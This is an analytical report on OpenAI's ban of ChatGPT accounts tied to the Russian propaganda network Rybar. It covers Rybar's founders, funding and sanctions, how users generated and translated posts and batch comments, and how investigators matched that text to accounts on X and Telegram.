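# Operation Fish Food: OpenAI's ban on ChatGPT accounts linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar

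## Journalism and government listings: what Rybar is

Operation Fish Food is OpenAI's name for the activity of ChatGPT accounts it banned for their links to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Russian media network built around a Telegram channel. OpenAI announced the ban on 25 February 2026 in a short notice, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), and an accompanying report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The report, part of a series on people who misuse OpenAI's products, covers Fish Food in four pages, alongside cases such as romance scammers in Cambodia and a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI, the users mostly typed in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some posts appeared under Rybar's own name, others on X and Telegram accounts with no declared tie to it. One user also worked on plans for covert campaigns in Africa, and one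 made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI did not say how many accounts there were or name anyone behind them.

OpenAI classed the case as a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It called the accounts a content farm, a source that mass-produces text for other accounts or sites to publish. Users generated the text by typing prompts, or instructions, into an AI model. One of the banned users asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients that included a network of amplifiers, which are accounts that repost or repeat material to widen its audience.

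Attribution is a judgment about who is behind an account, outlet or operation, together with the grounds for it. OpenAI attributed the ChatGPT accounts to Rybar. It wrote that at least some of them likely originated in Russia, but it did not claim that the Russian state directed them. Anyone trying to link Rybar to the Kremlin has to rely on journalists and governments, who have worked in very different ways.

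### The channel and its founders

Rybar became known as one of the Russian "milbloggers", who cover the war in Ukraine in military detail, mostly on Telegram and from a pro-war position. Some milbloggers are state media correspondents, while others are radical-right activists or veterans of the earlier fighting in the Donbas. Much of what the public knows about Rybar's origins comes from *Unmasking Russia's influential pro-war 'Rybar' Telegram channel*, the English account of an investigation that The Bell, an independent Russian outlet, published in November 2022.

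The channel started in 2018 and for four years dealt almost entirely with war and politics in the Middle East. Its writers clearly read Arabic and knew the region well. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Rybar switched to covering that war, and its following grew from 30,000 to more than 1.1 million within the year. It published five or six detailed reports a day, with maps that it updated quickly. CNN and Bloomberg used its data, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank whose daily assessments newsrooms rely on, sometimes linked to it twenty times in one report. Part of its appeal was that, unlike most of its rivals, it avoided insulting language about Ukrainians. The Bell judged its accounts of the fighting more or less objective.

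Rybar also published the coordinates of Ukrainian positions and boasted that the Russian army used its data for missile strikes. Its administrators said they ran the channel "to facilitate the work of the allied forces", as translated in Meduza's *Who's behind Rybar?* (2022).

Nobody outside could say who they were until that November. The Bell's reporter began with Rybarnaya No. 1, a chat group for the channel's keenest subscribers. A user there with the handle @real_pike, who called himself one of Rybar's administrators, was Denis Shchukin, a 44-year-old programmer from Moscow (*shchuka* is Russian for pike). When asked about the channel, he declined to "deanonymize our employees". A second former administrator in the group, RD, used the nearly identical handle @rea1_pike, called himself the owner of Rybar and chatted with subscribers in Arabic. RD said he came from Vladivostok, had graduated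 from the Defence Ministry's Military University and had served long tours in Syria and Iraq. The Bell suspected from the handles that RD and Shchukin were the same man, but the two accounts sometimes talked to each other, and their life stories and writing styles did not match.

Meduza's *The Bell releases the name of the creator of Telegram channel Rybar* (2022) recounts that a reader who knew the founder contacted The Bell after its first article and passed on his phone number. The Bell then identified him as Mikhail Zvinchuk, a 31-year-old military translator from Arabic. The details about Vladivostok, the Military University and Arabic all fit RD. On 25 November 2022, Zvinchuk told the broadcaster RTVI that he and his "colleague" Denis Shchukin had created Rybar. Independent reporting and Zvinchuk's own confirmation leave no reason to doubt who founded the channel.

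Accounts of his career differ. The Bell reports that he worked in the Defence Ministry's press service from 2015 to 2017, where he helped organise tours of Syria for Russian journalists. Other accounts say he also commanded a reconnaissance group in the special forces of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence, and left the armed forces only in 2019. If so, he was still serving when he co-founded Rybar, rather than a former press officer. The Bell says the channel began as a hobby. Both founders were fantasy enthusiasts, and Zvinchuk took the name from the Fisher King, a character in video games based on the *Wheel of Time* novels.

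### Who paid for it

Rybar's earliest reported outside backer is Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company and a media business that included the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that posed as ordinary Americans online around the 2016 US election. An employee of his Patriot Media Group told The Bell that Prigozhin noticed Rybar in 2019, about a year after its launch, and began to fund it. Rybar wrote a column for the Federal News Agency, one of Prigozhin's outlets, from June 2020 to August 2021. The editors there knew the contributor as Denis and believed he had been a military interpreter in Arab countries.

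The column was public, but the claim that Prigozhin funded Rybar rests on one employee's account, and published versions of that account differ. In Meduza's summary, Prigozhin paid, expected Shchukin to "perform certain tasks" for his other businesses, and stopped funding Rybar when Shchukin failed to do them. In The Bell's English text, Prigozhin "offered" to fund the channel, and the parties "separated peacefully" in 2021 or early 2022. The US State Department later wrote, without citing evidence, that Prigozhin had previously funded Rybar. He probably paid something for a while, but nobody has shown how much or what he got for it.

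The Kyiv Independent's *US offers $10 million reward for information on Russian media organization* mistakenly described Rybar as "founded by" Prigozhin, citing the State Department's rewards programme. The programme's wording was "previously funded by". Diffchecker's *rewardsforjustice.net* compares versions of the programme's page that a user saved in October and December 2024, and both say "funded". The channel already existed when Prigozhin came across it, and their association ended before the war made it famous.

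After the invasion, Rybar could sell advertising. A source who ran another anonymous Telegram channel told The Bell that a single advertisement started at 200,000 rubles, then about $3,300. The source said Rybar had long-term contracts with the state broadcaster Russia Today, with Prigozhin's Federal News Agency, and with pro-war channels tied to Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, and to a nonprofit that Putin created. People in the business estimated that Rybar spent 1.8 to 3 million rubles a month, perhaps a quarter of it on informants in Russia and Ukraine. The Bell counted at least ten staff, and one source thought some of them might earn as little as 30,000 rubles.

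Zvinchuk gave higher figures, telling RTVI in 2022 that Rybar had about 40 permanent employees and a budget of 4 million rubles a month, paid for by donations. It is odd that an outlet suspected of receiving state funding would claim a larger payroll than investigators had found. His account is also hard to reconcile with the reported advertising. Twenty advertisements at the lowest reported price would have covered the whole monthly budget. Rybar may have had both kinds of income, but the claim about donations rests on its owner's word, and the advertising rates come from anonymous people in the same business, who had their own reasons to talk.

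The most serious allegation in The Bell's investigation is also the least well supported. It comes from one source, who said that officers of the FSB, the domestic security service, took an interest in Rybar after the invasion, that Prigozhin may have helped with the talks, and that the channel has since been expected to publish what the FSB wants made public. The Bell warned that it could not verify this claim, but some retellings omit the warning.

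Rybar joked about the investigation, posting "We've been found out" and calling the article a fascinating fantasy story. It then asked Kiriyenko's favoured nonprofit to pay what Rybar's services were worth, and the Defence Ministry's spokesman to "finally pay for the mobilization ads". Rybar did run three promotional posts in October 2022 about the training of mobilised soldiers at Defence Ministry grounds. Three days later, reports appeared that the authorities planned to investigate Rybar and other channels for discrediting the army. The Telegram outlet Mash reported that the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had personally asked for this.

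### What governments have put on record

The strongest official evidence of Rybar's standing in Moscow comes from the Russian government, not from governments hostile to it. In October 2022, a general reportedly wanted the channel investigated. On 20 December, less than four weeks after Zvinchuk confirmed his identity, Putin signed an order appointing him to a working group on mobilisation and on the legal and social protection of soldiers. In November 2023, Zvinchuk received a state decoration, the medal of the Order "For Merit to the Fatherland", second class. Neither the appointment nor the medal proves that anyone gives him instructions, but both are evidence against the view that Rybar is a group of outsiders.

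Ukraine then sanctioned Zvinchuk in January 2023. GUR's *ZVINCHUK Mikhail Sergeevich*, an entry in the sanctions database of Ukraine's military intelligence service, describes him as author and co-owner of the Rybar channel and as host of a daily programme on Solovyov Live, a propaganda channel. The European Union added him to its sanctions list on 23 June 2023, in a batch of 71 persons and 33 entities, according to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1216 of 23 June 2023* (2023). The EU's stated reasons include his membership of Putin's working group, according to The Insider's *Montenegro to deport Russian pro-Kremlin war blogger and founder of Rybar* (2026). Anyone can check that membership against the Kremlin's own order, though such a check is rarely possible in this field.

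The American claims about Rybar are harder to check. In October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offered up to $10 million for information on foreign interference in US elections and singled out Rybar. It wrote that Rybar "receives funding for contracted work" from Rostec, the state-owned arms conglomerate, which the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2022. It also wrote that Rybar managed social media channels called #HOLDTHELINE and #STANDWTHTEXAS and had set up an X channel, TEXASvsUSA, to exploit the dispute over undocumented migrants crossing the Texas border. Fortune (2024) quoted the programme as saying the aim was to "sow discord, promote social division, stoke partisan and racial discord".

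The department did not publish a contract or explain how it had tied the channels to Rybar. Its October page named nine people. By December the list had grown to nineteen, each with a job: a developer of mapping systems, monitors in a monitoring department, heads of design, video and regional analysis, and a senior coordinator in a department for foreign-language resources. Shchukin was on neither list. If the job titles are right, Rybar was organised much like a mid-sized newsroom with a cartography desk, which fits Zvinchuk's figure of 40 employees better than The Bell's figure of ten.

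Zvinchuk took the $10 million reward as a compliment. According to The Record's *Prigozhin links, Kremlin funding put another Russian media company on US list*, he said it came as a complete surprise and that he would spend the money on Rybar's infrastructure and partner network if it ever reached him. He added that American attention showed "we are not just a Telegram channel". He had an interest in presenting it this way, because Rybar sells influence and benefits when a government describes it as influential.

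Britain has gone furthest. On 9 December 2025 the UK government (2025) sanctioned Rybar LLC and its director general, Zvinchuk. The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, spoke of a "network of affiliates in 28 languages", according to an agency report published by Firstpost, *UK sanctions Russian and Chinese entities over disinformation, cyber threats* (2025). The UK government's policy paper *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* says that the Russian government provides some of Rybar's resources, the Presidential Administration partly coordinates it, Rostec funds it, and it works with members of the intelligence services. The government also accuses Rybar of interfering in elections in the EU and in Moldova, where researchers have tied it to an outlet called REST Media.

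The paper provides no documents to support these claims. It ends with a note that some of the analysis draws on open sources and that other information may contradict it. The officials wrote that Rybar uses "AI-driven content", but the current text dates from 11 May 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI's report, so they may be repeating OpenAI on that point.

On 13 July 2026 Britain added ten Rybar staff to its sanctions list. The official notice, reissued by the Cayman Islands' financial regulator as CIMA's *Financial Sanctions* (2026), finally includes Shchukin, under the surname Vulf and as a director of the company. It also requires social media services, internet providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to keep British users away from content the ten provide. The legal test is low, requiring only "reasonable grounds to suspect", and the reasons given for most of the ten amount to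 their job titles. One, for example, is listed as supporting the destabilisation of Ukraine by working as a video producer at Rybar.

Eight of the ten were already on the American list of December 2024, several with almost identical titles. The British list is therefore weak as independent confirmation, since the two governments may well have used the same information, or one may have drawn on the other. Reporters have added a little biographical evidence. The Insider's *UK sanctions staff of Russian pro-war channel Rybar* describes the head of foreign-language resources, Tatiana Kosterova, as a former military police officer who has taught at St Petersburg State University since 2019, including at its military training centre. The investigative outlet Agentstvo was the source of that finding.

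The July listings were part of a joint British and European sanctions package against Russian cyber networks. *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie, lists the ten Rybar staff only under the British sanctions. It describes the EU's targets as hosting companies, a hacktivist group and people tied to malware. Zvinchuk, however, was still under both EU and British sanctions in October 2026.

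### The expulsion from Montenegro

On the morning of 9 October 2026, police in Montenegro detained Zvinchuk, his wife Valeria (Rybar's creative director) and three employees in Risan, a town on the Bay of Kotor. By the afternoon, all five had orders to leave the country.

The Insider, drawing on the Bosnian outlet Detektor, reconstructed the route. The group flew into Sarajevo from Germany on 2 October and was in Bosnia during its elections. On 6 October Rybar published a video roundup it had filmed there for Solovyov Live. The next day the team crossed into Montenegro by land. Montenegro is not in the EU but usually copies its sanctions, so the border police should have turned Zvinchuk back. He bragged online about getting in, telling followers that even with a travel ban "THERE IS A WAY" and that one could always run into "an idiot border guard".

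According to Vijesti's *"Ribara" Zvničuka i njegovu ekipu protjeruju iz Crne Gore* (2026), the police and the National Security Agency cancelled the five Russians' stay and ordered their expulsion, citing national and internal security, and officers took cameras, a filming drone and mobile phones. The authorities said they had "prevented potentially dangerous activity", in the translation of Meduza's *Montenegro expels founder of Russian pro-war Telegram channel Rybar* (2026), but did not say what the activity was. Prime Minister Milojko Spajić wrote that "no one will jeopardize our European future". Press reports were more specific. Murdoch (2026), in *Head of Russian military propaganda network to be expelled from Montenegro*, wrote of a suspected anti-EU operation, and The Jerusalem Post's *Russian war blogger expelled from Montenegro* referred to "charges" of spreading Russian influence.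 An expulsion order is not a criminal charge, and no court tested the suspicion before the five left.

The Russian side gave a different account, which the government newspaper Российская газета reported in *Основателя проекта "Рыбарь" депортировали из Черногории. Что известно* (2026). Zvinchuk said that his team had asked permission to film a documentary at the monastery of Cetinje, but the metropolitan did not reply and police came to the hotel. He said the police searched the group without making a written record, asked whether it had come to recruit foreigners for the war in Ukraine, held everyone for eight hours and kept the equipment, some of which the cameramen had rented. Rybar insisted that all five had been in the country legally.

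Senior officials in Moscow responded, which few bloggers can expect. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, took up the case, and Rybar later thanked her by name, along with the Russian ambassadors to Montenegro and Serbia. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, suggested taking Europeans and Americans for an "exchange fund". The Kremlin's spokesman was more restrained. He called the sanctions illegal but noted that breaking them is a crime in EU countries, and said Russians should keep that in mind when deciding how to act.

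Zvinchuk's boast about his travel ban makes the claim that his stay was legal seem doubtful, even if a border officer did let him in. But documentary crews also carry cameras and drones, and Montenegro has published nothing about any operation. The ban alone gave its police sufficient reason to remove him. The episode therefore adds little to what is known about Rybar's covert work.

In a less noticed case the month before, journalists from the Czech outlet Seznam Zprávy lured two Russians living in Germany, Vitaly Chashchukhin and Igor Dolmatov, to a meeting in Prague and secretly recorded them discussing their work for Rybar. Czech police questioned both and gave them three days to leave. At least this case includes a recording, and it places people who worked for Rybar inside the EU.

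### State instrument, or business with state clients

Several pieces of evidence support calling Rybar an instrument of the Russian state. Its founder worked in the Defence Ministry's press service, then joined a presidential working group and received a medal. The State Department and the British government say Rybar takes money from Rostec, a state-owned company. The British government also says that the Presidential Administration coordinates Rybar and that Rybar works with intelligence officers. Rybar published targeting information during a war and advertised military training. When its director got into trouble abroad, Russian diplomats intervened. No single item is conclusive, but together they make it hard to describe Rybar as independent in any ordinary sense.

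The argument that Rybar is a business starts with how it earned its money. The founders turned a hobby into a company, sold advertising at a set price, took Prigozhin's backing and kept operating after the break with him. Rybar criticised the Defence Ministry in 2022 sharply enough to be threatened with an investigation, and it defended General Alexander Lapin when Prigozhin and the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov attacked him. The Bell found it difficult to say which side Rybar took in the quarrels of the Russian elite, whereas the side state media take is usually clear. Even the State Department described the Rostec money as payment for contracted work, as a supplier would receive.

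Britain's wording also supports this conclusion. In the same policy paper, officials wrote that the Russian state tasks and funds the Social Design Agency directly, that the Presidential Administration tasks an organisation called ANO Dialog, and that Russia established and funds African Initiative, which employs intelligence officers. They described Rybar only as "partially resourced" and "partially coordinated", though they had every reason to use the stronger wording.

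The public evidence fits a private company with military roots and state customers better than it fits a disguised government department. This judgment about who controls Rybar could change if, for example, an instruction from the Presidential Administration leaked, but neither the American nor the British listing quotes one. Rybar could still be harmful as a private company, since a contractor can run a covert campaign as well as an agency can, and for more than one buyer. The documents that OpenAI found one user polishing were offers to unnamed clients.

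## Account records: what the users asked ChatGPT and Sora to do

OpenAI knew about those offers because someone had put them into ChatGPT. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see a user's prompts and uploaded files, the model's answers and the technical traces of each sign-in, none of which journalists and sanctions officials normally see.

Other cases in the same February report show how much OpenAI can learn from such records. It found that one group of users, which it placed in China, worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. In a Russian operation aimed at Africa, which OpenAI named "No Bell", a user pasted in Russian-language edits and feedback and attributed them to a manager. A scam worker in Cambodia asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

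OpenAI cannot see what a user does with a text after copying it, or what the same person writes with another company's model. The "No Bell" user, for instance, asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Google's Gemini. To trace the Rybar texts outside ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators had to search X, Telegram and the web, as any outsider would.

OpenAI's pages on Fish Food mix what the company read in its own records with what it found online. Like its other February case studies on influence operations, they are arranged under four headings. "Actor" covers whom OpenAI banned and where they probably were, "Behavior" how they worked, "Completions" (the industry's word for a model's answers) mainly what they produced, and "Impact" how widely it spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an August case study about a self-described expert community called the International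 Burke Institute, makes the two kinds of evidence easier to tell apart by replacing the middle two headings with "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity".

### From prompt to post

OpenAI wrote that the accounts "translated and generated" content, so some of the work behind the Russian, English and Spanish posts was translation. For the Russian posts that came from Russian prompts, the users had ChatGPT write or rewrite material for Rybar's home audience rather than translate it.

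OpenAI published an example in each language, all generated from Russian prompts: a Russian post on Rybar's Telegram channel, an English post on a Rybar-branded X account, and a Spanish text with a Rybar infographic on a website called Andalucía Morisca. Other texts appeared on Rybar's main website. OpenAI did not explain how the Spanish text reached Andalucía Morisca, which does not carry Rybar's name. The site's owners may have had an arrangement with Rybar, or they may have copied the text on their own.

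Little of this is deceptive in itself. OpenAI's October 2025 report described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI said it looks for patterns of behaviour. A Rybar employee who translates a Rybar post for a Rybar account is doing what people in many newsrooms do. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so any user there broke its rules by signing in, but that alone would not make the activity covert.

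The short English comments made the operation covert. The person OpenAI calls the main user generated them in batches, several from one prompt. In August 2025, for example, the main user pasted in an article by REST Media and asked for a set of comments about it. OpenAI found posts with exactly the same wording as the generated comments on X and Telegram accounts that declared no tie to Rybar and appeared to belong to people in different parts of the world. When separate accounts post comments from the same batch, they look to readers like unconnected people who agree.

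OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to those accounts. One person might have run all the accounts, or the main user might have passed the comments to other people who ran them. The accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models did not write.

Most of the covert activity in the case came from this one user, who wrote the batches of comments, promoted REST Media and asked for help with the African proposals. The rest of the case is mainly a media company using ChatGPT to write and translate its own posts.

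OpenAI described the content of the texts in only two sentences. The texts typically praised Russia and allies such as Belarus, criticised Ukraine, and accused Western countries of foreign interference. The REST Media article, for example, accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. OpenAI did not break the themes down by language, so it is unclear whether the Spanish texts had a different message from the Russian ones.

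The themes are also poor evidence of who wrote the texts. The "No Bell" user praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The operators behind the Burke Institute posts criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. OpenAI called the Fish Food content typical of covert Russian influence operations over the years, so it could have come from Rybar or from many other pro-Kremlin groups.

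### The Sora videos and the press

OpenAI described the promotional videos in one sentence. It did not say how many there were, what they showed or whether Rybar published them. As described, they were advertisements. The users sent their planning requests to ChatGPT.

Some press coverage confused what the users did with ChatGPT and Sora. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI blocks Kremlin-linked propaganda network using ChatGPT* (2026) wrongly stated that the network had reportedly used Sora to develop plans for psychological operations. The mistake may have come from condensed wording. Three hours earlier, the opening lines of Ukrainska Pravda's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian propagandists* (2026) had said that the propagandists "planned psyops and created videos using Sora", which could be read to mean that they used Sora for both. Further down, the article correctly called the videos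 promotional clips. Its source, dev.ua's *OpenAI blocked a network of Russian propaganda media accounts*, described both the planning and the videos correctly.

Some press coverage also got smaller details wrong. Nasha Niva's *Blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian Z-channel "Rybar"* (2026) reported that the texts had appeared on "dozens of other accounts", but OpenAI wrote only of "a range" of accounts and gave no total. Several outlets took Fish Food to be the name of OpenAI's action against Rybar, when it refers to the users' activity. The Insider's *OpenAI blocks network of accounts linked to the Russian pro-war Telegram channel*, otherwise an accurate summary, described it as the company's operation to block the accounts.

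### How OpenAI hedged

OpenAI described the accounts as "linked to" Rybar, which doesn't specify the kind of connection. The users could have been employees, freelancers or partners. OpenAI was more specific about the main user, who it said sought help with commercial plans "on behalf of" Rybar. Someone who drafts a company's sales material very probably works for it or with it. OpenAI said less about what tied the other users to the network.

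The statement that "at least some of the accounts likely originated in Russia" is hedged twice. "At least some" allows for users in other countries, or for accounts that OpenAI could not locate. Users abroad would not be surprising, since the two men in the Czech recording lived in Germany. "Likely originated" is a judgment only about where the activity came from.

OpenAI has used firmer wording in other cases. It wrote that the accounts in the Burke Institute case "very likely" originated in Russia, and *Operation "Stop News"* (2024), its study of accounts that produced articles and posts for a set of websites, stated without qualification that the activity originated there. The February report attaches no percentages to these phrases, so readers can only rank them. The wording used for Fish Food, "at least some" and "likely", is among the weakest.

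OpenAI also wrote only that the accounts "appear" to have served as a "content farm", because it could see the text in ChatGPT and again on X but not how it got there. The phrase "no declared relationship" describes only what an account shows the public, and the account may still have a hidden owner. OpenAI did not qualify its statements about the languages, the Sora videos or the texts on Rybar's own channels, which its staff could see in the company's records or on public pages.

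### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts or the model versions of ChatGPT and Sora. It dated only one prompt, the REST Media request, and only to the month, so the work could have gone on for weeks or years. It also did not say how many texts the users generated, so readers cannot tell whether the posts it printed were typical or the most striking of thousands. Nor did it name the rule the users had broken.

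OpenAI also did not say whether ChatGPT refused any of the requests. The published posts show that ChatGPT produced their text, but for the African proposals, OpenAI wrote that the user "asked" ChatGPT to translate, edit and help draw up plans, and did not describe the answers. Press reports that Rybar used ChatGPT to plan operations therefore go slightly beyond what OpenAI disclosed.

OpenAI has published most of these details in other cases:

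| Detail | Fish Food | Other OpenAI cases |
|---|---|---|
| How the investigation began | Not given | A lead from Meta ("No Bell"); indicators in a Meta report ("Stop News"); AI-generated social media posts (Burke Institute) |
| Number of ChatGPT accounts | "A set" | One ("No Bell") |
| Use of VPNs | Not given | Yes (Burke Institute) |
| Working hours | Not given | Mainland Chinese business hours (the group that OpenAI placed in China) |
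| Refusals | Not given | ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister |

The most important omission is how OpenAI first found the accounts. If a government had told OpenAI they were Rybar's, its finding would be less independent of the American and British listings than it looks, and weaker corroboration than if its staff had traced suspicious comments back to Rybar without help. OpenAI may have withheld this to avoid teaching future users how to escape detection. That would be a fair reason to withhold its methods, but it is hard to see how publishing the number of accounts would help anyone escape detection.

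### Evidence that one company holds

All of this depends on records that only OpenAI can read. OpenAI chose which of them to publish and released only a selection, and it has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, an OpenAI official told reporters that the company had multiple investigations still under way.

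*AI propaganda factories*, a researcher's essay in TechLetters, argues that serious operators will run smaller models on their own machines and never appear in a threat report, because companies can easily detect and shut down users of hosted models such as ChatGPT. If so, the published cases over-represent careless operators. Rybar only partly fits this argument, since it is a large, well-known network under sanctions in several countries, and people working on its behalf still used an American chatbot. OpenAI had no way of knowing whether they also used local models.

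Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's evidence, which is the best answer to the charge that it is selective. Anyone can look for the posts that OpenAI printed and, while they remain online, see which accounts published them and when. Outsiders cannot confirm that ChatGPT wrote the posts, that they came from a single prompt, or that the person who typed the prompt also worked on the African proposals. They cannot check the proposals at all, because OpenAI found no matching activity in Africa. The evidence for the comment batches is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the plans, even though both come from the same account.

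Public posts alone would often not reveal such a network. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that, in an earlier influence campaign, it could not have connected a set of tweets with a set of web articles without seeing the users' AI activity. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's centre on foreign malign influence, makes a similar point about the August case in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. She writes that AI labs have "unique insight" into activity that social media platforms and governments may miss. She wants the labs to report on it routinely, partly to give journalists and academics leads to follow.

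Goldstein and DiResta (2024), responding to OpenAI's first threat report in *Propagandists are using AI too—and companies need to be open about it*, argued that such reporting should become the industry norm, but that companies should also share data. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, compares three ways of getting usage data to researchers: donations by users, companies' transparency reports, and direct sharing. The Fish Food pages are a transparency report, so OpenAI decides what outsiders see. Such reporting has spread beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations, and also relies on records that only the company holds.

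A second company's records can provide a better check. Brandt writes that in the Burke Institute case, Meta reviewed information from OpenAI, disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had also tried to plant fabricated papers on academic research sites. OpenAI did not mention a comparable review of the Rybar accounts by X or Telegram.

The accused can also contest the evidence, as the Burke Institute did when it argued that other people citing it is not evidence of coordination (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Rybar had made light of earlier exposures, so a reply to OpenAI would have been in character. But The Insider and The Record, in the latter's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*, included no comment from Rybar on the ban and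 did not say whether they had asked for one.

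## Text matches and server traces: how accounts and outlets were tied to Rybar

Investigators found the posts that outsiders can check by searching X, Telegram and the wider web for comments that ChatGPT had generated for banned users, and noting which accounts had published them. OpenAI reported exact matches, meaning posts with identical wording, for "many" of the main user's English comments.

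Two people almost never write the same comment by accident. If a writer had only two equally good choices for each word of a thirty-word comment, there would be about a billion (2^30) possible comments, and real writers have far more choices. An exact match on anything longer than a slogan is therefore strong evidence that two texts have a common source.

A match between ChatGPT output and a post does not show which came first, because a user could paste in an existing tweet, ask for a light edit and get it back almost unchanged. Dates can settle the question. In another February case, a campaign defending a Russian guru detained in Argentina, OpenAI reported that a user edited an article on 26 October and that it appeared online on 27 October. OpenAI gave no such dates for the Fish Food comments. However, a single prompt produced several comments that also appeared on separate accounts,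 which is hard to explain if the posts came first.

Exact matching also misses edited text, so the matches OpenAI found are a minimum. In the "No Bell" case, a news website in Ghana published an article after someone had removed ChatGPT's long dashes from it, which left one sentence garbled. A search for the original sentence would have failed.

Researchers who cannot see a model's output have to compare posts with one another, using looser measures. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did this with X posts about Armenia in *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). Its script weights each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, by multiplying its frequency in a post by the logarithm of the ratio of all posts to posts that contain it. A word found in every post gets a weight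 of zero, so only distinctive wording counts. The script compares the weights of two posts and gives a score from 0, for posts with no terms in common, to 1, for identical posts. DFRLab treated scores above 0.75 as high similarity.

This method catches reworded posts. Two of the accounts DFRLab flagged had posted near-identical messages in campaign after campaign, but identical ones in only two cases. The method also produces more false alarms because, as DFRLab acknowledged, journalists covering the same election use the same names and terms without coordinating. OpenAI's investigators avoided that problem because they already had the text they were looking for.

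### Tweets, Telegram posts and REST comments

OpenAI published three sets of matches from the main user's account. In one, the user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. They did not report finding the seventh, which may have been dropped, reworded, or deleted after posting.

Four Telegram posts, each from a different account, came from another batch. The second quoted the first, and the fourth quoted the third. One user had generated both sides of each exchange, though followers of these accounts would have seen different commentators quoting each other.

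The remaining set promoted REST Media, an online outlet launched in June 2025. After the main user asked for comments on its article about German influence in Moldova, three of them appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article. OpenAI described this as a match of "content" rather than "text", slightly looser wording than it used for the others. It also wrote that the channels belonged to the same group that had carried the user's other comments, which suggests a regular arrangement rather than a one-off contact.

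These six accounts published six different tweets, all generated from one prompt. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the accounts simply copied one another's posts. Each text must have gone from ChatGPT to its account separately, unless the whole batch first appeared somewhere all six could see, such as a private chat. Sharing a list of ready-made tweets that way would also be a form of coordination.

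### Who ran the accounts

A match connects a post to a prompt, but it is very weak evidence of who controls the account that published the post. OpenAI could not establish how the texts reached the accounts. The main user or close colleagues may have run all the accounts, Rybar or a middleman may have paid the owners to post, or sympathetic owners may have taken texts from a common pool without payment.

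OpenAI had better evidence on this point in other cases. In the Argentine campaign, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that called for twenty posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. In "No Bell", Facebook's public transparency settings showed that some of the supposed African news pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggested the operators had acquired it from a supplier. OpenAI reported no comparable instructions or ownership details for the Rybar comments.

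The best outside evidence comes from gnidaproject, a team that tracks Russian disinformation in a newsletter. In *Disinformation update*, the team traced part of the material in OpenAI's report to X accounts called "Nadira Ali", "American Citizen", "Johnny Midnight" and "THE REAL DARK JUDGE". It had already linked these accounts to the distribution network of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories through fake news sites and social media. The team traced the REST comments to the Telegram channels The Islander, DD Geopolitics and European Dissident, and linked each channel to identifiable commentators, but did not describe any of them as Rybar staff.

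These names make it less likely that one person at Rybar ran everything, as do the accounts' other posts, some of which OpenAI's models apparently did not write. The size of the largest X account is another reason for doubt, since it is much easier to hire or befriend the owner of an account with more than 600,000 followers than to build one. But accounts also change hands, as "Farmtown5" did, so a familiar name on a profile does not prove who writes the posts.

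Paid posting is common enough to be a serious possibility. Gnidaproject's *Disinformation update* from late 2025 reports that a Massachusetts man behind a pro-Trump X account told CNN he had accepted an offer of $100 from a pro-Kremlin podcaster to post a video. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes how undercover journalists from the BBC and the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă joined a Moscow-linked "digital army" in Moldova and gained access to its secret Telegram groups and online training sessions, and how the BBC identified ninety accounts.

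Campaigns in Kenya are the clearest example of why identical wording is poor evidence that accounts share an owner. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes accounts that flooded X with similar or identical posts, often within a short period. More than fifty of the accounts behind the hashtags appeared to belong to an initiative by a marketing firm that hires content creators and influencers. An earlier Mozilla Foundation study, reported in VICE's *Verified Twitter Users in Kenya Are Being Paid to Spread Disinformation*, put the pay at $10 to $15 a day. It also found that campaigns rented verified accounts, whose owners may not know what will be posted from them.

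Distributors do not always need to be paid. A prominent German-language distributor of Storm-1516 stories told the broadcaster NDR that he got them from an activist in Brazil and received no payment, according to gnidaproject. Another X user carelessly posted a screen recording that briefly showed the private chat in which they had received a Storm-1516 video. Researchers traced the sender, an account called "Vladimir Putin News", to a blogger in Pakistan. gnidaproject considered the blogger a middleman with no direct connection to the operation's core.

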